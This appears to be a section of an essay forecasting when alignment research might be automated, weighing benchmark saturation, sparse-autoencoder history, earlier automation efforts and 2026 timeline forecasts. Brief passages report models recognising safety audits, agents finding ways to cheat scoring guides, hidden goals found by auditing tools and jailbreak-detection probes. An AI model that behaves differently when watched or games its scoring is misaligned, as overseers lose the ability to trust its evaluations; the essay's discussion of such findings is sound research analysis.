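Philosophers usually raise the reference class problem against the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, also face versions of the problem. He proposes that all probabilities are fundamentally conditional. If so, the probability of automation by 2029 is always conditional on treating it as a particular kind of event. Hájek concedes that this leaves a practical problem, because someone who has to act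 still needs to know which conditional probability to use.

### Benchmarks that saturated quickly

AI benchmarks are one candidate class. Many have saturated within a few years, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI launched in July 2025, is an extreme case. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes it as 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, and gives an early record of 13%, by OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. Later OpenAI models scored 31% (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). In September, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI system had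 solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026).

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring. This doesn't seem to have inflated OpenAI's scores, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. Repairs to the test may account for part of the jump from 38% to 88%. The changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) shows that Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, between the two results. If all 19 originally had wrong reference answers, a solver that was always right would have scored only 62% on the original 50.

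If automating alignment research is like saturating a benchmark, it could happen soon after someone writes a good test for it. A test that appeared in January 2027 and lasted as long as Tier 4 would be saturated by March 2028.

The best reason to use this class is that it covers the same technology. The models that saturated Tier 4 come from the companies that hope to automate alignment research, and the same general models do both kinds of work. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years earlier, OpenAI's researchers were elated when a model scored 55% on primary-school problems, on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. Not long ago, people expected mathematics to be among the last fields AI would transform.

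The best reason against the comparison with mathematics is also in Mint's article. Answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so developers can train models on their mistakes. Much of alignment research has no such training signal, as we saw with the agents whose papers the NeurIPS authors rejected.

Even in mathematics, saturating a test doesn't automate the field. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a follow-up test of 68 open problems, chosen from 652 for their interest and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). The new test may also be saturated soon, since an unreleased OpenAI model has, according to Mint, solved several hundred other open problems within a few weeks, but that would only be further evidence about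 work that a computer can check.

### Sparse autoencoders

Another class of past cases is earlier interpretability programmes, of which SAEs are the best documented. In 2023, researchers trained SAEs on a small one-layer language model and found features for Arabic text and citations in scientific papers, among others. By 2024, they had applied the method to much larger models and found features such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

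In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with jailbreaks that weren't in the detector's training data. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the network's activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. They thought SAEs might do better, because a detector that relies on a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

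The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training data, and one using about 20 features fitted the data but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstructed activations than on the originals, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information.

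Smith and colleagues also criticise a common way of scoring SAEs with automated interpretability, which is to average the scores of randomly chosen features. This gives a feature that is always active the same weight as one that is rarely active, so an SAE can score well even if its most frequently active features are hard to explain.

Other groups had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs had no consistent advantage over simple methods for detecting concepts in text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results for SAEs disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority, although it didn't consider SAEs useless.

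Later defenders argue that these were the wrong tests. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out that in each negative result, the researcher had named the concept in advance. A researcher who already knows the concept can collect examples of it and train a probe. SAEs do better when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, for example when asking which concepts in a headline predict how many people will click on it. Google DeepMind's team came to a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery and credits them with helping to extract a model's hidden goal.

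The dispute continues in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper that tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The paper also used real activations to compare normal SAEs with versions that had part of the SAE fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the normal ones scored 0.90. These results make it harder to tell from the usual scores whether an SAE has found anything real. They don't refute the claim about discovery, because a tool can suggest useful hypotheses without finding most of the true features.

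About 18 months passed between the first SAE results on a language model and Google DeepMind's change of priorities, and the field still disagrees about the value of SAEs. This history suggests that impressive early results often need a year or two of practical tests before anyone knows what they are worth, though it doesn't imply a particular date for automation. In an invented example, each new approach to automating the research takes 18 months to test properly and has a one in ten chance of succeeding. Two approaches could be tested one after the other between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With a one in three chance for each approach, it would be 56%.

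This class of cases is the closest in subject to what we want to predict, and it shows how a forecast can fail. Someone who extended the 2024 trend in reconstruction scores would have predicted higher scores, but not whether the tool would be useful.

The main objection is that an SAE is a technique, while an AI researcher uses techniques. If SAEs fail at a task, an agent can try a linear probe instead, as people did. The same experiment counts as a failure for SAEs and a success for linear probes, so a class of "interpretability methods" would have a much better record than a class of "ambitious interpretability programmes". Choosing SAEs as the typical case therefore determines much of the forecast.

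### Earlier attempts to automate research

Automated machine learning is one of several older programmes explicitly meant to automate research. Auto-WEKA, from 2013, chose a learning algorithm and its settings for a given dataset, which had been laborious for experts. A few years later, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google had a program design neural networks by proposing thousands of them, training each and learning from the scores. On a small image-recognition benchmark, the best network was about as accurate as the best human designs. But people had specified which kinds of network the program could propose, and in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search could match a leading method of this type.

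Automated machine learning became a useful tool, and researchers moved on to work it couldn't do. Human researchers designed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017.

Robot scientists are a similar case in biology. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about which genes in yeast produce certain enzymes, planned experiments to test them and ran the experiments itself. They reported that the evidence supported 12 of its 20 hypotheses. Adam completed a whole cycle of research, but people had chosen the question and supplied a model of yeast metabolism. Its successor, Eve, screened possible drugs, but people still do most biological research.

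To turn such cases into a probability, we can use Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen in *n* years, and we start out with no idea of its yearly probability, the probability that it happens within the next *m* years is

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

By the end of 2026, about 13 years had passed since Auto-WEKA and 17 since Adam's results, and AI hadn't taken over research in either field. If we pool the two fields, *n* is 30. With *m* at 3, the probability of full automation by the end of 2029 is 3 ÷ 34, or about 9%.

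This figure depends on which cases we include. With automated machine learning alone, it is 3 ÷ 17, or 18%. If we add DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules, *n* rises to 91 and the probability falls to about 3%. The rule also assumes the yearly probability never changes, which is doubtful when the technology is improving quickly.

This class has the advantage of showing whether machines took over a field of research, which is the outcome we care about. It also shows how people can automate one part of the work and then spend their time on the rest. But none of these older systems could read a paper, write arbitrary code or change the question when an experiment failed, and language models can attempt all three. If the older systems stalled because they lacked this generality, their record is a poor guide to systems that have it.

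### Dated predictions about AI

A forecaster can also look at how earlier predictions about AI turned out. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the champion in a match until 1997.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied such predictions more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, which at the end of 2026 would mean 2041 to 2051. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. If people give the same answer in every decade, we learn little from it about when AI will arrive.

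Recent short-term predictions, by contrast, have tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Ajeya Cotra's software engineering forecasts, discussed earlier, were also too cautious.

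These errors concern different kinds of prediction, so they don't cancel out. The predictions that were too optimistic were mostly about broad achievements decades ahead, with no measured trend to extend. Those that were too pessimistic were about scores on particular tests within a few years. A prediction that alignment research will be automated by 2029 is short-term, like the ones about test scores, but its subject is broad and hard to measure, like human-level AI, so it is unclear which way to adjust it.

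This class is still worth using because it includes the mistakes forecasters actually make, which the other classes leave out. However, it doesn't give a probability of automation by itself. A forecaster can only use it to decide how far to adjust a probability from another source, and here we can't tell whether to adjust it up or down.

### How the weights decide the answer

The other three classes can each supply an estimate. In an invented example, benchmarks give a 70% probability that alignment research is automated by the end of 2029, interpretability programmes 20% and earlier attempts to automate research 10%.

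The last two are close to the rough calculations above. The 70% requires an extra assumption, because benchmarks show how often tests saturate, not how often fields are automated. A forecaster might give a 90% probability that a good test of alignment research will be saturated by 2029, and judge, without a benchmark result to go on, that there is an 80% probability that AI can do the research if it is. Multiplying these gives 72%.

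If we don't know which class is the right one, we can give each a weight *w* that reflects how likely it is to be right, and take the average:

P = w₁ × 0.7 + w₂ × 0.2 + w₃ × 0.1

| Benchmarks | Interpretability programmes | Earlier automation | Automated by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 48% |
| One third | One third | One third | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 24% |

Two forecasters who agree on every past case can therefore give forecasts that differ by a factor of two. Moving a tenth of the weight from earlier automation to benchmarks adds six percentage points to the forecast. Someone who reports only "48%" hides the weights, which are the assumption that matters most, and readers can't tell whether a later change in the forecast comes from new evidence or new weights.

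### Choosing by causal similarity

One reply is that the weights needn't be arbitrary, because we should give more weight to the class of past cases whose outcomes have the same causes as the outcome we want to predict. A benchmark saturates quickly when developers can score answers automatically, train on the scores and let models make many attempts. Benchmarks are a good guide to the parts of alignment research that share these features.

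This seems right, but it supports a different calculation from the weighted average. The benchmark class fits the parts of alignment research that have a clear score, and the older attempts to automate research may fit the rest better. If the criterion requires AI to do all of the work, the probability of meeting it can't be higher than the probability of automating the hardest part. With 70% for the gradable part and 10% for the rest, the probability of automating both is at most 10%, whatever the weights.

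The average is appropriate when one class describes the whole task and we don't know which, while the upper limit applies when different classes describe different parts. So a forecaster who thinks benchmark progress will carry over to ungraded work can defend about 48%, but one who thinks it won't can't justify that figure by giving benchmarks a large weight. A looser criterion, such as AI doing most of the work, would raise the limit because the gradable part might be enough to meet that criterion.

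Judging cases by causal similarity also brings back the inside view, because we need a theory of why robot scientists stalled before we can decide that language models differ from them in a way that matters. A useful check on such theories is the question Kahneman asked the curriculum expert, whether anything set their team apart from the others. The expert could think of nothing favourable. A forecaster of alignment automation can point to the generality of language models, and should then look for past cases in which greater generality did or didn't lead to automation. The rejected NeurIPS papers are one case in which greater generality didn't lead to automation.

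### Averaging over classes

Someone who distrusts causal theories could give every class the same weight. With the three classes in the example, this gives 33%, but the result depends on how we group the same past cases. If we count benchmarks in mathematics and in programming as separate classes, both at 70%, four equal weights give 42.5%. If we instead separate automated machine learning from robot scientists, both at 10%, the result is 27.5%.

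Statistical methods can help when there are many predictions to check. If a weather forecaster uses a poor reference class, it will rain on far more or fewer than 30% of the days given a 30% chance, and the forecaster can correct the method. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that making many predictions at once reduces the reference class problem, but that statistical tools alone can't solve it for an individual case. Alignment research will meet a given criterion for the first time only once, so a forecaster can't learn from repeated trials how much weight to give each reference class.

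Averaging is still better than picking one class without saying so, because the forecaster has to consider cases that count against their view. But the range from 10% to 70% is more informative than the average, because it shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of class.

### Giving up the outside view

A more radical reply is that past cases are irrelevant because AI capable of research has no precedent. Kahneman and Lovallo's work is a reason to be suspicious of this, because people tend to think their own case is unique even when it isn't. But some cases really are new in ways that matter. Nobody before 2023 had a system that could discuss a research paper and then write the code to test it, and a strict outside view would have to ignore this.

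It is hard to forecast without relying on past cases at all. Extending METR's time horizons, for example, assumes that this trend will continue as some earlier trends did. Part of the disagreement may be about words. *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people use the two terms in several senses, and that Kokotajlo has proposed replacing them with more precise ones. An "outside view" forecast of 2029 could come from a count of similar cases, an extrapolated trend or a survey of experts, and evidence that one of these methods works well doesn't show that the others do.

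Even if automating alignment research is unprecedented as a whole, a forecaster can still take the outside view on narrower questions. One question is how often an interpretability method that does well on its developers' measure later beats a simple baseline on a practical task. SAEs mostly lost to baselines at detecting and steering known concepts, but did better at finding unknown ones. Researchers could check dozens of other methods the same way, once they agree on which tasks to include. A second question is how often, and by how much, experts' ratings of AI systems' open-ended research rise after a related benchmark saturates. There are few cases so far, but each new model adds one. A forecaster who puts the probability of going from a saturated test to automated research at 80%, as in the example above, could then compare that number with these results.

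## How much should the record change a forecast made on other evidence?

A forecaster can make a forecast before looking at any interpretability results, by comparing alignment research with past cases or extrapolating a general trend in AI. Bayes' rule then determines how much those results should change the forecast.

### Bayes' rule

To apply the rule, the forecaster lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability. They multiply each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that outcome were true. Then they divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. This shifts probability toward the outcomes that made the evidence more likely.

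In an invented example, a forecaster uses other evidence to assign a 30% probability to alignment research being automated early (by the end of 2029), 35% to the middle period (2030 to 2034) and 35% to late (after 2034, or never). They think a record as good as that of 2023 to 2026 had an 80% chance of appearing if automation comes early, 60% if it comes in the middle period and 40% if it comes late.

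For early automation, the product is 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.24. The three products add up to 0.59, so the new probability is 0.24 ÷ 0.59, or 41%. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a forecaster who thinks selective reporting would have produced a good record almost regardless of the truth.

| Outcome | Before | Chance of such a record | After | Chance with selective reporting | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
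| Early | 30% | 80% | 41% | 90% | 32% |
| Middle | 35% | 60% | 36% | 85% | 35% |
| Late | 35% | 40% | 24% | 80% | 33% |

If reporting is selective, the same results raise the probability of early automation by 2 percentage points instead of 11. A forecaster who thinks the two accounts of the record are equally likely can average the two sets of probabilities, which gives 35%, 35% and 29%.

Only the ratios between the chances matter, so 8%, 6% and 4% would give the same result as 80%, 60% and 40%. An impressive record should therefore change the forecast only if that record is more likely in a world where automation comes early than in one where it comes late.

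Those chances are hard to estimate because the forecaster has to imagine that automation comes late and then judge what interpretability agents would have achieved by 2026. If automation is late because AI systems are bad at choosing research questions, they might still have learned to explain circuits by then. The ratio would then be close to one.

### Counting the same progress twice

Khan and colleagues' comparison of four models suggests that interpretability agents get better mostly because the language models that run them do. A forecaster who starts from a general trend in AI capabilities, such as METR's time horizons or Epoch AI's index, has therefore already accounted for the main cause of the interpretability results.

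Suppose the forecaster in the example first updates on general capability trends, using the chances of 80%, 60% and 40%, and gets 41%, 36% and 24%. If they then update again on the interpretability record, using the same chances as if it were separate evidence, they get 51%, 34% and 15%. The extra 10 points for early automation come from counting the same progress twice.

The forecaster should ask instead how likely the record was under each outcome, given the trend they have already used:

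P(date | trend and record) ∝ P(date | trend) × P(record | date and trend)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". If better models would have produced roughly these results anyway, the chances of seeing them under the three possibilities might be 52%, 50% and 48%. The forecast would then move only from 41%, 36% and 24% to 42%, 35% and 23%.

To find out what the record adds, researchers could plot each model's interpretability score against its score on a general capability index and fit a line. A score that falls on the line adds no information beyond the index. If the line predicts that a model will explain 60% of a circuit's components and the model explains 85%, that result is new information. Consistent gaps of this kind across several models would be a reason to change the forecast for interpretability. Changing the forecast for the rest of alignment research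 would also require evidence that the pattern extends to other work, such as models with unusually good interpretability scores also doing unusually well at other alignment tasks.

A few results in the record could change a forecast based on general benchmarks. Haklay and colleagues' agent could choose its own experiments, but it matched published accounts no better than a single pass by the same model. General benchmarks gave no reason to expect this. The result suggests a later date, although it comes from one model and six circuits. Natural language autoencoders suggest an earlier date, because they helped auditing agents find a hidden goal. People invented that tool, and a forecaster who followed only the models' general abilities would have missed its effect.

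### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. Its April update moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both use the same model of AI progress. Lifland writes on the project's blog that the biggest difference between their forecasts outside the model's parameters is probably "vibes", because the progress of coding agents feels faster to Kokotajlo.

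In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods for dating the automated coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version of the second method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20, so the time remaining is

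5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of about May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue "independently" gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The forecasts' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated methods would be, because all three quantities rise when the same models improve and the same person chose the parameters for each. The AI Futures Project also concedes that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

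In its August update, the group also settled on forecasting dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without deliberate slowdowns. Until then, some of the forecasters had made that assumption, while the documentation had implied the opposite.

The third revision followed METR's investigation of Anthropic and was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, mainly forecasts a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% probability that this would happen before 2029. Now all the forecasters expect it in 2027, if nobody substantially slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% probability that AI will be able to automate all white-collar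 work before 2028.

They based this on several extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in research taste (the ability to judge which experiments are worth running) gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. METR considered the staff polls behind the last date very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

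The revision was large because the evidence was unexpected. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

A surprising measurement can mean that the forecast was wrong or that the measurement is. In another invented example, a forecaster gives a 4% probability to a speed-up of at least 1.7. An investigation would report one 80% of the time if it were real, and 15% of the time if it were not. After such a report, the probability that the speed-up is real is

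(0.04 × 0.80) ÷ (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.15) ≈ 18%

If the chance of a false report were only 2%, the answer would be about 63%. So how much to update depends heavily on how often an investigation like METR's would report a large speed-up when there isn't one.

METR estimates the total acceleration at about 2 times but considers anything from 1.3 to 3 possible, according to Infobae. METR also warns that its index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. If the total were 1.3 and AI had the same 80% share, AI would contribute a factor of only 1.24. Naam reports a growing gap between METR's trend and real research tasks, which also suggests slower progress.

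Part of the November revision may also have been overdue. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had already published about their internal pace. A forecaster who had accounted for those publications should update less on the report, because it partly confirms what they said. Zvi puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below.

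### Slower forecasts and conditional ones

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates, from a survey run between 20 April and 11 May. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, most of its panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

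The median expert gave this an 80% probability. The median year, assuming it happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by 80% gives rough unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's definition sets a high bar, but so does automating all white-collar work, which the AI Futures Project thinks AI has a 35% to 65% chance of being able to do before 2028. The definitions therefore don't explain most of the difference. The conditions and timing explain some of it, because the panel didn't assume that nobody would slow development, and it answered six months before METR's report.

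The panel's short-term forecasts already looked cautious by the end of the survey. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, forecasts that if time horizons keep doubling about every four months, AI systems could in 2026 manage tasks that take a person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. Given the trend, this follows almost entirely from arithmetic. A 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, after 2.7 doublings, in January 2027. The uncertainty is in whether the trend continues and whether the tasks resemble real research.

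Anthropic also describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, AI does most AI development work while people set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems design their own successors. Anthropic considers the first unlikely and thinks the evidence points to the second, but it doesn't give probabilities for the three.

None of these forecasts gives a date for automated alignment research. An AI system could qualify as a superhuman AI researcher before anyone has good reason to trust its work on alignment, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August update, suggested that poor alignment could also delay the automated coder, because unreliable systems are less useful.

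*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* does forecast alignment research, but it predicts the order in which areas of AI research will become ten times as fast because of AI, not the dates. It scores five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as the quality of feedback and the need for new insights, and takes a weighted average. A higher average means that AI should speed up the area sooner.

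Capabilities research has an average score of 6.45, and safety research has an average of 5.21. Interpretability scores 5.53 and alignment theory 4.04, so a forecaster who accepts these scores should not expect success in interpretability to carry over to alignment theory immediately.

The scores are one person's judgements, averaged with those of three AI models, and the ranking depends on how the factors are weighted. Interpretability beats improvements to pre-training, at 5.37, only because it needs less computing power. If we halve the weight on that factor, interpretability falls to 5.13 and pre-training rises to 5.92. The forecaster also considered setting up prediction markets but found it hard to write questions with clear enough criteria. That may be one reason dated forecasts for alignment research are so rare.

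| Source | Target | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Not clearly stated | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Development as fast as is technically feasible | Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
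| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median year assumes this happens before 2100 | 80% before 2100; median year 2050 for experts |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Tasks that take a person weeks | The trend in time horizons holds | Possible in 2027 |
| *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* | Tenfold speed-up in each research area | None | Most capabilities research before safety research |

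### Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" and that an automated alignment researcher is in sight. Early in 2025, he was worried enough about models deceiving and cheating to write an internal memo. Over the rest of the year, Anthropic's models did much better in automated audits like Petri's, and simple changes to the training data seemed to be enough to produce the improvement.

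Models can recognise such audits, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so scores might improve only because models have become better at recognising them. Leike replies that Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and that the finished model was less aware and better behaved. He concludes that awareness contributed fairly little to the improvement.

Leike's case for automation starts with his own team, where Claude writes almost all of the research code, reads most of the transcripts and runs standard experiments with little help. He admits that the team made little progress in 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success, and that alignment research is one of them. But he thinks researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas, including weak-to-strong supervision and keeping untrusted models under control.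 In other areas, he thinks they could write a scoring guide and refine it until agents stopped finding ways to cheat.

Choosing directions takes only a small part of his team's time. If models turn out to be bad at it, he suggests having them try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and replicate them several times.

Leike also mentions an informal poll, one of the few measurements of alignment research itself. Around the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output is proportional to headcount, the tools made the teams 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. Anyone could ask this question again each year, and it resembles the choice that defines an automated coder.

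The strongest reply, in a comment on Leike's essay, concerns correlated errors, which Bowkis and colleagues also warn about. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, but replication by copies of one model doesn't remove an error they share. Suppose each run of an experiment reaches a wrong conclusion 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of five runs is wrong about 6% of the time. But if half of each run's errors are common to all runs, the majority is wrong at least 10% of the time, however many runs there are.

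The commenter adds that people can't check the fuzzy judgements separately, because an agent makes them throughout its work, such as when it decides what to plot and which pattern to report. This is a problem for Leike's suggestion to filter the results, since the model that misjudged an experiment may also do the filtering.

Leike's partial answer is that a human-level automated researcher would be working in his team's own field, so people could still read and understand its work. He also expects the transition to be gradual. People might then catch shared errors by doing some of the research independently. But that would take time, and Leike himself warns that AI capabilities may soon improve much faster.

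### Africa's case for human judgement

Leike cares most about how much of the work AI does, while David Africa asks which part limits progress. In the March 2026 essay discussed earlier, Africa divides research into four categories. The first is execution to a clear specification, such as training an SAE on a chosen layer. He expects AI to automate this category almost fully within 6 to 12 months. The second is open-ended technical work, such as working out what a feature or circuit represents. The third is turning a vague concern into a precise question, for example by defining deception well enough to test for it. The fourth is judging which directions a field should pursue.

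He expects AI to make the third kind of work perhaps twice as productive, with no sudden change within 18 months, because such work is hard to check, has little training data and draws on several fields at once. Of the five research agendas he considered, three had explicitly not found the right precise questions. He calls the quantitative evidence on this category "thin" and asks readers to suggest a benchmark.

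Nearly all of the automated interpretability record falls into the first two categories of this division. Africa and Leike would both have expected agents to get better at labelling features and explaining circuits. The record was therefore about equally likely on either view, so by Bayes' rule it is weak evidence for one over the other.

Anthropic makes the strongest reply to Africa. It argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

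Anthropic compared models' proposed next steps with its researchers' choices at 129 moments in their sessions with Claude, all selected because the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Each model saw the work up to that point, and another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged the model's proposal against the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. The sampling error on each figure is about 4 percentage points, so the rise is probably real.

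However, at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Most of the problems also began with a clear question, such as "why does this training run keep crashing?" The test is therefore better evidence about Africa's second category than about his third. The same is true of preliminary results that Halstead cites from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, because the tasks had checkable answers.

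Africa gives several reasons he might be wrong. Researchers might find new ways to check claims about alignment, which would bring the third kind of work closer to the second. Taste might also turn out to be a search through many options, which models can do quickly. If Lifland and colleagues are right and a superhuman AI researcher arrives before Africa's 18 months end in September 2027, his claim will probably fail. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, in a summary quoted by ETV Bharat, said that as of November METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

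### What each kind of forecast requires

A forecaster could use the record to give a calendar date, a probability by a given year, a conditional statement or a near-term prediction for a named task. These forecasts need different amounts of evidence.

| Form | Invented example | What the forecaster needs | When others can score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | "July 2028" | A common measure, its growth rate, a threshold and evidence of carry-over | When the date passes or automation arrives |
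| Probability by a year | "40% by the end of 2028" | A criterion, a starting forecast, and how likely the record is under each outcome | At the end of 2028 |
| Conditional statement | "If blind reviewers accept most of an agent's alignment papers in 2027, 60% by 2030" | Evidence linking the condition to the outcome | In 2030 or earlier, if the condition is met |
| Near-term prediction | "An agent will pass this test by December 2027" | A fixed test, a recent baseline and someone to run it | On the stated date |

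Forecasting a calendar date requires the most evidence from outside the record. Pfau had to take his growth rate from METR's general tasks, and OpenAI has not stated how it would test whether it has met its March 2028 goal.

A probability can reflect weak evidence, because the forecaster can change it by as little as one percentage point. But a single outcome reveals little about whether 40% was the right number. A conditional statement is most useful when people can check the condition well before the outcome, as with the reviewed papers. People can't confirm Anthropic's condition, that the trend holds, until just before the forecast comes true.

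A near-term prediction covers much less than the long-range forecast, but its result can be used to update that forecast. After using general capability trends, the forecaster had put the probabilities of early, middle and late automation at 41%, 36% and 24%. Suppose that, given those trends, an agent has a 70% chance of passing some interpretability test in 2027 if automation will come early, 60% if it will come in the middle and 50% if it will come late. A pass would raise the probability of early automation to 46%, and a failure would lower it to 32%. If the three chances of passing were equal, the result would not change the forecast, however impressive it was.

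### A prediction with a pass mark

Even a careful prediction can be hard to score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI systems wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that the prediction had failed, then found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed (Planned Obsolescence, *hurtling through 2026*, 2026). The AI Futures Project had to estimate many of the quantities in its own scenario before it could grade them. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the estimate to 75%.

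The following prediction is invented. It uses the kind of test that Khan and colleagues ran in June 2026, when the best average score for describing a circuit's components was 0.59 out of 1.

> There is a 60% chance that, by 15 December 2027, an interpretability agent will average at least 0.75 out of 1 for its descriptions of the components of 40 new circuits. After 1 October 2027, people with no part in building the agent write 40 short programs of the same kinds as in the 2026 test and turn them into networks. They publish nothing until the test is over. The agent runs on the public model with the highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index on 1 November 2027. It gets one attempt, with the same tools as in 2026 and at most three rounds per component. Two people who don't know which model wrote the descriptions compare each description with the program and score it from 0 to 1. The lower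 score counts, and the result is the average over all components. If nobody has run the test by 15 December, the prediction is void.

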